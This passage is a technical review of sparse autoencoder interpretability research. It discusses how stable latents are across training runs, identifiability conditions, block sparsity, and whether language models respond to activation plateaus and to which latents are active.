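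A cluster in Gemma is a clearer case of meaning carried by strengths. It is active on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One latent is active throughout, and others respond to phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". "Many of" and "almost all of" share the active set {amount, some, all}, but the "some of" latent is stronger in "many of" and the "all of" latent is stronger in "almost all of". Clarke and colleagues found a fairly continuous shift from one to the other. The active set therefore leaves out part of the meaning, since "many of the passengers survived" and "almost all of the passengers survived" are different claims.

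In another Gemma cluster, the strengths of two latents vary with the size of the number named, from "two" to "ten". Strengths can also reflect ambiguity. GPT-2 has separate latents for "how" in questions and "how" as a matter of degree, as in "how difficult this is". When the context leaves the use unclear, both are active at intermediate strengths. A set containing both latents shows that both readings are possible, but not which is more likely.

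These examples come from a search for interpretable clusters, so they do not show how common such clusters are. In GPT-2, clusters became smaller and less frequent as the autoencoder grew from 768 to 49,152 latents, and Clarke and colleagues conclude that they are mainly a feature of small autoencoders with coarse latents. A Gemma autoencoder with fewer active latents per token also had more distinct categories of amount. Both results fit the calculation for the circle, where using more, narrower latents moves information from the strengths to the active set. But Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in autoencoders with at least 32,768 latents, so width alone may not be enough to move this information.

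### Selecting blocks instead of latents

Quirke and colleagues suggest mixing binary and continuous latents, because some concepts are discrete and others are continuous. A different approach is to make the choice of concept discrete and the position within it continuous. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this by dividing the code into blocks of *b* numbers. In two of their three designs, the autoencoder keeps the *k* blocks with the greatest length and sets the rest to zero. Within an active block, all *b* numbers can take any value, positive or negative:

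x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … (summed over the active blocks)

Here each z is a short list of coordinates, and each D is the group of directions they apply to. The active blocks show which concepts are present. A block's length shows how strongly its concept is present, and its coordinates show where in the concept the input lies. For the days of the week, one block with two coordinates could replace the four latents and would be active for every day.

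In a test on artificial sums of shapes much like those of Bhalla and colleagues, each block explained between 93% and 97% of the variation in its shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. This test favours blocks because the researchers built the data from the kind of structure that blocks assume.

Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each kind of code needs to describe activations from the image model DINOv3 to a given accuracy. Blocks of two to four numbers gave the shortest descriptions, partly because listing the active blocks takes fewer bits than listing individual latents. For example, choosing 16 of 4,096 blocks takes about 148 bits, while choosing 64 of 16,384 latents takes about 600, although both codes have 64 active numbers. Even when blocks could hold 16 numbers, the average block used only about three dimensions. This suggests that many visual concepts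 vary along a few dimensions rather than on a single scale from weak to strong.

A well-known group of neurons in the image model InceptionV1 responds to curves at different angles. Each ordinary latent covers only some of these angles, but a single block covered all of them, and its coordinates traced the angle as a closed loop.

With blocks, the active set is no longer meaningful at the level of individual latents. Rotating the coordinates inside a block and adjusting its directions to match leaves the reconstruction unchanged, as rescaling a single latent did earlier. But unlike rescaling, rotation changes which coordinates are zero or positive, so only the set of active blocks stays the same. That set can serve as a symbol for "day of the week" or "curve" more cleanly than a group of overlapping latents can. But Tuesday has no active set of its own because it is a region inside a block,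 and identifying it requires the coordinates.

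## How much the active set depends on the autoencoder

An active set lists latents by number, and the numbers refer to one trained autoencoder's *dictionary*, its full list of decoder directions. If a second autoencoder learned the same directions in a different order, {1, 2} in the first might correspond to {7, 4} in the second, and a table could translate between them. If the second autoencoder learned different directions, no such table exists, and {1, 2} is a symbol only for the autoencoder that produced it.

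### How many latents two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. They matched the latents of two autoencoders one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes the average similarity between paired vectors. They did this once with the encoder rows and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

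Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other autoencoders, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so some latents must be far more reproducible than others.

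Some of the unshared latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other run responded to something else, and the cosine between the two was only 0.10. So one autoencoder can have a clear latent for a concept that another autoencoder lacks.

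Sharing fell as the number of latents or *k* grew, and rose with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an autoencoder with only 15 latents five times and found that 93% of them matched between runs. The wide autoencoders that offer the most sets are the least reproducible, which makes it harder to use sets as symbols.

Autoencoders with similar reconstruction quality can also have different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2% of the latents strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

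### Stable and unstable latents

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. Roughly half were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the two studies used different models, layers and widths, and this test doesn't use the encoder.

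Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Multiplying these rates by the number of latents of each kind gives about 38 stable and 3 unstable latents among the 64 active on a typical token. An active set is therefore more reproducible than the full list of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents.

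The rule for activating latents makes a large difference:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU autoencoder is the most stable, even compared with a TopK autoencoder that reconstructs about equally well, but it uses nearly three times as many active latents. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more stable than TopK. More training improves stability only up to a point. In the main TopK setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

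Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no latents were stable, yet automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. A plausible description is therefore poor evidence that a latent will appear in another run.

### Different directions in the same subspace

Latents can be unstable without being noise, because several features may lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than there are features, and different sets of directions can then describe that subspace about equally well. The earlier days-of-the-week example shows how this affects active sets. Its four ReLU latents pointed at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on a circle. Suppose a second autoencoder has its four latents at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees.

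| Day | Angle | First autoencoder | Second autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 15° | {1, 2} | {1, 4} |
| Tuesday | 66° | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| Wednesday | 118° | {2, 3} | {1, 2} |
| Thursday | 169° | {2, 3} | {2, 3} |
| Friday | 221° | {3, 4} | {2, 3} |
| Saturday | 272° | {1, 4} | {3, 4} |
| Sunday | 324° | {1, 4} | {1, 4} |

Both autoencoders reconstruct every day perfectly, but the first gives Monday the same symbol as Tuesday, and the second gives it the same symbol as Sunday. Renumbering the latents cannot remove this difference, because the two autoencoders group the days differently.

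The usual test, a cosine threshold of 0.7, would miss the difference between the two active sets. Each latent in the first autoencoder is 45 degrees from its counterpart in the second, a cosine of 0.707, so all four count as shared. But when the latents are matched by number, the average Jaccard similarity between the active sets is only 0.62.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether something like this could produce unstable latents. They generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs still agreed on the plane itself more closely than chance would explain. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also approximated those of other runs well.

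The subspace that Gerasimov and colleagues found is large. The unstable latents' span had an effective dimension of 59–65% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Two runs could share a subspace of that size and still differ in almost everything inside it. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises in this way.

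### Similar dictionaries with different active sets

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They match the decoder directions of two runs one to one and average the cosines, ignoring sign. For TopK autoencoders on language models, they report an average of about 0.80. The share of latents that match could still be much lower. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.8, but only half would pass the 0.7 rule.

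In an artificial test, they also found that TopK recovered the true directions much better than ReLU, scoring 0.97 against 0.63. Their TopK autoencoder had the correct number of features and the correct *k*, which nobody knows for a language model, and this may explain why the result seems to conflict with those from GPT-2. When they gave an autoencoder twice as many latents as there were features, it still matched the true directions with a score of 0.95, but separate runs matched each other with a score of only 0.77. When several good latents are available for one feature, different runs can learn different ones.

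These measures all compare dictionaries. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) also compared active sets in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents and *k* = 40, matched the latents between runs, and encoded the same activations with each autoencoder. For Pythia-160M, the matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, in line with Song and colleagues, but the active sets had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.40, or about 23 of 40 latents in common. For the image model DINOv2, the Jaccard similarity was 0.52, or about 27 of 40.

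This is far above chance, since two random sets of 40 would usually share no latents. But retraining the autoencoder changes the active set about as much as adding an unrelated sentence before a prompt did in Mei and Ma's experiments, where the similarity was 0.38. The comparison is rough because the models and autoencoders differ.

Even identical dictionaries do not guarantee identical active sets. Suppose a dictionary contains these four directions in a plane:

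d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.894, 0.447), d₄ = (0.447, 0.894)

The activation (2.0, 1.5) equals 2.0·d₁ + 1.5·d₂ and, up to rounding, 1.86·d₃ + 0.75·d₄. Two encoders could therefore use the same decoder, make no reconstruction errors, and return {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which share no latents. Nelson and colleagues prove a general version of this for a dictionary built to have the problem. A stable dictionary is therefore not enough to guarantee a stable active set, but the proof does not establish how often trained dictionaries allow such alternatives.

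### The amortisation gap

An encoder can also select a different active set from the one a sparse-coding solver would find. The solver searches separately for each activation, whereas a trained encoder *amortises* the work by applying the same weights to every activation. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

Nelson and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that picks one direction at a time. It picks the direction most aligned with the activation, fits its strength, and subtracts the result. It then repeats this on what remains, refitting the strengths of all the directions picked so far after each pick.

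Using only d₁, d₂ and d₃ from the example above, with *k* = 2, shows the difference. If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the activation (2.0, 1.5) gets scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 2.46. TopK keeps latents 1 and 3, which overlap heavily, and reconstructs the activation as (4.2, 1.1). The solver picks latent 3 first, but subtracting its contribution leaves (−0.2, 0.4), which points towards d₂ and away from d₁. It then adds latent 2 and reconstructs the activation exactly, with strengths of about 2.24 for latent 3 and 0.5 for latent 2. A trained encoder can learn better weights than these, but it has to use the same weights for every activation.

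On artificial data, with autoencoders that allowed negative strengths, the active sets from two runs had a Jaccard similarity of 0.49 when computed with the ordinary encoder and 0.91 when computed with the solver on the same dictionaries. An encoder that refined its output over five steps reached 0.997.

On real activations, the solver made agreement worse. With TopK dictionaries, it lowered the similarity from 0.40 to 0.35 for Pythia and from 0.52 to 0.32 for DINOv2. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction on both models but less consistent sets than the ordinary one-pass encoder. A weak encoder is therefore not the main reason active sets differ between runs on real data. The one-pass encoder may even help agreement, because a solver can choose different latents in response to small differences between two dictionaries.

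These figures compare one run with another. Nelson and colleagues do not report how much the encoder's set and the solver's set overlap for the same activation, which would measure the gap directly. But the two methods must sometimes produce different sets, because their scores differ.

### When two autoencoders would have to agree

There are mathematical conditions under which two autoencoders must find the same latents. Song and colleagues use an older theorem by Hillar and Sommer about dictionaries in which no two codes with at most *k* active latents give the same output. If two such dictionaries reproduce the same data exactly, and the data include a particular collection of codes, the dictionaries are the same up to the order and scale of their directions. For *d* latents, the collection has this many members:

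k × (d choose k)²

For *d* = 16,384 and *k* = 32, that is about 10²⁰⁰. No dataset could contain a collection that large, though a smaller one might be enough. In their 2025 preprint, Song and colleagues wrote that training a TopK autoencoder directly optimises for what the theorem requires. In the published version, they say only that such autoencoders *can* meet the theorem's conditions, and that nobody can directly verify the condition on the data.

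Nelson and colleagues prove a result that allows for small errors and involves only the active sets that occur in the data. Unusually, they match whole active sets before working out which individual latents correspond.

Suppose many inputs have the active set {1, 2} in the first autoencoder. Their reconstructions all lie in the plane spanned by d₁ and d₂. The second autoencoder has only finitely many possible active sets, so at least one, say {4, 7}, must be active on a sizeable share of these inputs. If the activation strengths vary enough, a few of those inputs are enough to determine the plane. Both autoencoders reconstruct these inputs accurately, so the plane of {4, 7} must nearly coincide with the plane of {1, 2}. The same holds for larger sets of *k* latents, with *k*-dimensional subspaces in place of planes.

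Suppose that {1, 3} also occurs and corresponds in the same way to {7, 9}. The direction d₁ lies in both of the first autoencoder's planes, so it must be close to both of the second autoencoder's planes. The proof assumes that the directions in any two active sets are nearly perpendicular, so if the second autoencoder's two sets had no latent in common, no direction could be close to both of their planes. The two sets must therefore share at least one latent.

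The two sets cannot share more than one latent. If they did, their spaces would also share a direction perpendicular to d₁. This direction would lie close to both of the first autoencoder's spaces, but those come close to each other only along d₁. The single shared latent, latent 7, is therefore the counterpart of latent 1. The rest of the proof shows that any other two sets that share only latent 1 also lead to latent 7, and that no two latents have the same counterpart.

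The two dictionaries and the two codes are therefore nearly the same, apart from the order and signs of the latents. The active sets can still differ slightly, because a latent that is very weakly active in one code may be off in the other.

### Whether real activations meet the conditions

Nelson and colleagues call the crucial assumption *richness of supports*. For every latent, the data must contain two active sets that share that latent and no other. This would be easy to satisfy if active sets were random. Two random sets of 40 out of 4,096 latents that both contain a given latent would share no other latent about 69% of the time.

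Real concepts, however, are nested. This hierarchy makes formal concept analysis attractive, but it can break the assumption. In the table of four animals, only the robin {a, b, c} and the penguin {a, c, d} have latent *a*, and they also share *c* because every bird is an animal. No two active sets share only *a*, so we cannot use the argument to identify it. The same is true of any latent that is active only when a more general latent is also active. A single latent that was active for every input would make the argument fail for all the others.

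Nelson and colleagues assume richness and do not report testing it on real activations. A simple partial test would be to encode a large sample of text and check, for each latent, whether any two active sets share only that latent. Finding such a pair would confirm the assumption for that latent, but failing to find one might only mean that the sample was too small.

They measure how close the directions are to perpendicular by taking the 80 latents with the largest scores for an activation and calculating a number that is zero if their directions are exactly perpendicular. It was 0.18 for the TopK autoencoder on Pythia, compared with about 0.10 for random directions in 768 dimensions. This is fairly low, but it is an average, and the theorem requires a limit that holds for every pair of active sets.

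The requirement on reconstruction is much further from being met. With *k* = 40 and exactly perpendicular directions, the proof holds only if every error is below roughly 0.7% of the largest activation's length. The mean squared error on Pythia is 0.166 for activations of length 1, which corresponds to a typical error of about 41% of that length. The theorem therefore explains what would make two autoencoders agree, but it doesn't guarantee that the ones people use will agree.

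While translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak. They replaced it with a stronger one, but the Lean proof does not include the step that derives the required variety from the new assumption.

Changes to TopK had mixed results. Allowing negative strengths raised the similarity of active sets from 0.40 to 0.63 for Pythia but hardly changed it for DINOv2. Adding a penalty that pushes directions towards being perpendicular gave 0.53 for Pythia and 0.59 for DINOv2. However, allowing negative strengths can make the active set less useful as a symbol. In the six-latent autoencoder worked by hand earlier, it would merge each pair of opposite latents into one, so the active set would no longer distinguish a direction from its opposite.

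### Whether there are atoms to find

A more ambitious claim is that the activations themselves have one correct decomposition. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* features from a fixed list, with directions that keep different sparse combinations distinguishable. It proves that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary of this kind with the same size and sparsity can describe the activations. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2*K* active latents for some inputs.

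The proof relies on a different and very demanding kind of richness, in which *every* combination of *K* features must occur, with varied strengths. The animals also lack this richness, since no animal in the table both flies and swims. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that atomic features exist.

It is useful because, under further assumptions, it predicts that an autoencoder too small to hold all the features should learn mainly the ones most prevalent in its training data, and that a larger one should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with autoencoders for two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the latents in autoencoders of size 4,096 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Across five collections of text, autoencoders trained on different collections shared 26–59% of their latents.

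They also found that some general latents disappeared as the autoencoder grew and came back when it grew further. For some concepts, absorption may therefore be a problem only at intermediate sizes, if the sparsity is chosen well.

If latents persist in this way, conjunctions should carry over to wider autoencoders better than exact patterns. {1, 2} can still serve as a symbol in an autoencoder that keeps latents 1 and 2 and adds 10,000 others, but hardly any input will keep the same complete active set. However, 30% of the smaller autoencoder's latents did not persist, so the evidence fits a common core of latents better than a complete list of atoms.

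### What to compare instead

Since active sets do not transfer reliably, one could instead compare the subspaces that latents span. Unlike individual latents, subspaces survive a change of axes, but they have no boundary that separates the inputs falling under a concept from the others. In the circle example, the latents of both autoencoders span the same plane, but that plane, like the blocks described earlier, could at most identify "day of the week", not Monday. Barez and colleagues suggest that broad clusters of related latents may also be more consistent than the latents themselves, though a cluster would be a similarly coarse symbol.

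Comparing the inputs that a symbol picks out fits the extensional view of concepts better. Suppose {5, 9} in one autoencoder and {12, 30, 41} in another are active on nearly the same sentences about birds. The two sets then have almost the same extent, even though their latents differ in number and direction. One could measure the agreement with an F1 score on new inputs, without matching any latents. One would still need a way to choose which sets to compare, and the extents of two sets could match on ordinary text but differ on unusual inputs.

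One could avoid choosing by comparing the autoencoders' complete partitions of the data. Each autoencoder groups together the inputs that have the same active set, and one can measure how often two autoencoders agree on whether a pair of inputs belongs together. Exact patterns hardly ever recur in real autoencoders, so the comparison would need to count similar active sets as matches or use only a small selection of latents.

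Disagreement between partitions can also be useful, because part of what looks like instability is information that a single dictionary leaves out. In the days of the week example, each autoencoder gives some days the same active set, but no two days have the same pair of active sets, so the two autoencoders together identify all seven days without using activation strengths. For example, Monday is the only day with {1, 2} in the first and {1, 4} in the second.

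For practical purposes, researchers could agree on one dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting autoencoder. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents. Active sets would still depend on the chosen dictionary, but much less on the randomness of a single run.

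## Whether the model responds to which latents are active

Agreeing on one dictionary would settle which latents count as active, but it would not make the language model respond to which ones are active. The thresholds are part of the autoencoder's encoder, while the model's later layers receive the activation itself and multiply it by their own weights. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains sparse codes at one layer to predict sparse codes at the next, but the language model it studies still passes dense vectors between layers.

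In the earlier example, the activations (0.51, 3.0, 0.1) and (0.49, 3.0, 0.1) fell on opposite sides of a threshold, so one had the active set {1, 2} and the other {2}. As inputs to the language model, they differ only by 0.02. The model might still have its own thresholds, which one can look for by changing an activation gradually and recording when the output changes.

### Plateaus and jumps

The first experiments of this kind used GPT-2 small. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel took an activation from near the start of the network, at the last token of a ten-token text. They turned it step by step towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed, and put each altered version back into the network. The next-token predictions barely changed until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees, then changed quickly. When they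 started instead from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change at once. They call the flat stretch around a real activation an activation plateau.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation to another instead. (The residual stream is the vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.) They used models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pair of prompts began with "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with either "very" or "in". As the activation moved from the first prompt's to the second's, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed close to that of the second. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output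 changed at a fairly even rate, which Janiak and colleagues take to mean that both activations lie in the same stable region. Untrained models showed no such jumps, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models.

Part of this shape may come from how researchers measure the output. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that KL divergence, a common measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, gives a step-like curve even when the perturbation comes after the last layer, where hardly any computation remains. They therefore measured the distance between final-layer activations instead. The sharp rise remained, but the stretch before it sloped gently upwards rather than lying flat. The network thus responds weakly within a plateau, but small differences there still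 change its final-layer activations.

In *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the source of the jumps in GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and narrowed the boundary between them, so the sharpness of the jumps depended mainly on how many layers separated the perturbation from the measurement. The plateaus disappeared when they held the outputs of the feedforward blocks constant along the path, but holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The jump therefore builds up over many layers and is barely visible just after the perturbed layer, whereas a latent has a single threshold at one layer.

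### Noise suppression

The usual explanation for plateaus is error correction. Features stored in superposition interfere with one another, so a network that computes with them has to remove the resulting false readings before they accumulate. Heimersheim and Mendel propose that plateaus are a sign of this correction.

Suppose the later layers respond to a feature only when its reading changes by more than 1. In 768 dimensions, a step of length 10 in a random direction changes a typical reading by about 10/√768, or 0.36, which is below the cut-off. A step of the same length along one feature's direction changes that feature's reading by 10. The explanation therefore predicts both plateaus and *sensitive directions*, along which the output changes after a shorter step than in a random direction.

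Heimersheim and Mendel seemed to confirm the second prediction when they found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards a random vector with matching statistics. But Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that moving towards a target also removes part of the original activation, which itself has a large effect. When they instead moved the activation along the difference between two other real activations, the effect was hardly larger than with random vectors. In a note added to the original report, Heimersheim says he is now less confident in its results on sensitive directions.

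### Directions that matter more than their mixtures

In a newer experiment that avoids this problem, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned activations at an early layer towards each of two directions and towards mixtures of them. They recorded the angle at which the resulting change near the end of the network passed a set level. If the network suppresses noise but responds to features, activations should have to turn further towards a mixture of two feature directions than towards either direction alone to reach that level.

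Let *u* and *v* be the distances moved along the two directions, each divided by the distance that would be enough without the other. The response reaches the set level when

uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

If *p* is 2, this is a circle, and an even mixture has to go as far as either direction alone. If each direction had a fully independent threshold, *p* would be infinite and an even mixture would have to go 41% further.

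| Directions | Average *p* |
|---|---|
| Differences between paired prompts | 2.42 |
| Decoder directions of latents | 2.28 |
| Directions found by searching for a large effect | 2.21 |
| Three kinds of control direction | 2.03–2.05 |

The paired prompts differ in one property, for example "He ran home" and "She ran home". The strictest control averages the differences between randomly paired texts, so it has the statistics of real activations but no shared concept. The result for paired prompts held in six open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their own results. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the paired-prompt directions towards random ones, *p* fell steadily to 2.

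The difference from the controls is consistent but small. At a *p* of 2.28, an even mixture of two latents' directions has to go only about 4% further than either alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true *p* is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the network's features. In a toy network with known features, *p* was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. This fits the results for language models, but the toy network is so different from them that its numbers are a weak guide.

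The result for latents is narrower than the one for paired prompts, since it covers only the 33 most active latents of one autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B. A high *p* is also not enough to identify a feature, because in preliminary experiments a search for directions that maximise *p* found some that did not otherwise behave like features. The result doesn't depend on noise suppression being the correct explanation for plateaus. They might instead occur because training made the network robust for some other reason, or because its later layers pull activations back towards the curved surface on which real ones lie.

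### Two sets of thresholds

These experiments are some evidence that a network has fairly discrete internal states. For an active set to be the symbol of such a state, the encoder's thresholds would also have to lie roughly where the network's output changes.

The plateaus are so large that the model is unlikely to respond to the exact set of active latents. GPT-2 activations at the layer in question typically have a length of about 56, so turning one by 40 degrees moves it about 38 units. The smallest margin among thousands of latents is usually tiny (see the section on thresholds), so the active set must change many times across a plateau, while the model's predictions barely change.

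Janiak and colleagues found the same mismatch inside the network. Between two unrelated prompts, the output typically crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer's feedforward block changed sign. The on-off pattern of these gates is analogous to an exact pattern of active latents, and most changes in it had no visible effect. However, Shinkle and Heimersheim found that neurons switched somewhat more densely at the boundary than elsewhere. A single switch may therefore matter little, even if many switches close together mark a real change.

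The model's output can also change while the set of active latents stays the same. According to Giglemiani and colleagues, Jack Lindsey found in 2024 that removing a latent affected a model more than doubling the latent's strength did, as one would expect if the model responded mainly to whether the latent is on. But weakening the latent, which leaves it in the active set, affected the output almost as much as removing it. Removal may also have had a larger effect than doubling because, as Lee and Heimersheim found, taking away part of an activation generally changes the output more than adding something new.

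A direct test would increase one latent's contribution from zero and record where the encoder turns the latent on and where the model's output starts to change quickly. Lee and Heimersheim came close by adding the directions of inactive latents to GPT-2 activations. All the latents they tested had more effect than directions drawn uniformly at random. Whether they also had more effect than random directions that matched the statistics of real activations depended on the type of autoencoder and its sparsity. However, they averaged the curves over about two million tokens, so steps at different points on the individual curves would average into a smooth slope. Giglemiani and colleagues list the search for such thresholds as future work.

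### Activations assembled from latents

If a network responds only to which latents are active and how strongly, any plausible collection of latents should make a plausible activation. Giglemiani and colleagues called this the "bag of SAE latents" hypothesis and tested it in GPT-2 small in 2024. They encoded a real activation, replaced its active latents with others while keeping the strengths, and decoded the result. They then moved the original activation towards this synthetic one and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest.

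The synthetic activations were of three main kinds. The simplest used latents chosen at random. The second replaced each latent with one that is active about equally often. The third used the frequency of the strongest latent and gave each new latent about the same cosine with the strongest one as the latent it replaced.

The table compares each kind of target with real activations. The last two columns are based on the step at which the output changed fastest. They give the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of that step for the target and for real activations, so 0 means the distributions are identical. The second-to-last column uses steps of fixed length, and the last uses steps that are a fixed share of the distance to the target.

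| Target | Average step (fixed length) | Gap, fixed length | Gap, share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Latents matched for frequency and cosine | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Random vector with matching statistics | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

With steps of fixed length, random latents do little better than a random vector, and matching frequency and cosine closes most of the gap. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that real activations have a structure that a bag of latents lacks. The last column weakens this conclusion. Much of the advantage of the matched latents seems to come from lying closer to the starting point, and once the steps allow for distance, the random latents do slightly *better* than the matched ones. (The paper's text describes the random latents as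 worse in this setting too, which contradicts its own figures.)

The second test gives clearer evidence against the bag-of-latents view. Giglemiani and colleagues started from the synthetic activations and moved towards random vectors. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. Synthetic activations whose latents were matched only for frequency had the weakest plateaus, and those whose latents were also matched for cosine similarity had plateaus about as strong as those of random vectors. Reconstruction error explained little of the difference. Even with realistic strengths, then, a set of latents did not put the network into the kind of stable state that a real activation does.

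This doesn't rule out active sets as symbols, because the sets that real inputs produce may be special. Giglemiani and colleagues did not control for which latents tend to occur together, and the groups that Clarke and colleagues found meaningful were ones that do. The result does count against treating every subset of a dictionary as a possible state of the network, so the enormous numbers of available sets calculated earlier are even less informative than they looked.

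### What reconstruction errors do

Another way to test whether a code contains what the network uses is to replace the activation with its reconstruction. Lee and Heimersheim recount that in 2024 Wes Gurnee tried this in GPT-2 small and found that it changed the predictions much more than replacing the activation with a random point equally far from the original. The autoencoder's errors seemed to lie in directions that disrupt the predictions unusually strongly.

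One worry was that training an autoencoder to minimise distance had led it to leave out things that matter to the network. Noise suppression suggests a more favourable explanation, that the errors are harmful because the autoencoder has found the right directions. If latents line up with the directions the network uses, errors in their strengths will be concentrated along those directions, while a random error of the same size spreads thinly over all directions and has little effect.

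Lee and Heimersheim showed that much of the effect came from using uniformly random errors as the comparison. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random error falls mostly in directions to which the network is insensitive. They instead used errors of the same length that pointed along the difference between two random vectors with the statistics of real activations. On average, the reconstructions had an effect similar to that of these new errors, though it was larger at some layers and smaller at others. This explains most of the puzzle and removes most of the support it gave to either reading, but it does not explain the variation between layers.

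A small effect on the output can also be misleading. End-to-end autoencoders are trained directly to preserve the network's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim found that their reconstructions can be far from the original activations while barely changing the predictions, yet their latent directions had less effect than those of ordinary autoencoders. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end autoencoders may use parts of activation space that real activations rarely occupy. If so, a code could preserve the output without describing the network's usual states.

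Tests on newer models show smaller losses, although they use different measures. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, and replaced one activation at a time. The F1 score on its task changed by at most 0.014, and between 87% and 98% of outputs agreed with the originals. But in early layers, the reconstruction error was sometimes larger than the difference between two activations that the study was meant to measure. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an autoencoder whose reconstructions make the model predict text better than its own activations do. These reconstructions change the model's computation, so a low prediction loss does not prove that a reconstruction is faithful.

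All these tests insert the full reconstruction, which uses the latents' activation strengths as well as which latents are active. They measure how well the whole code replaces the original activation, but can't separate the contribution of the active set from that of the strengths.

### Making the active set the message

The remaining option is to change the network. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted a trained autoencoder into a language model and slightly adjusted the model's weights to work better with its reconstructions. For Gemma Scope autoencoders, this removed 30% to 55% of the extra prediction loss caused by the insertion. The model's later layers then receive the reconstruction, which still depends on how strongly each latent is active as well as on which latents are active.

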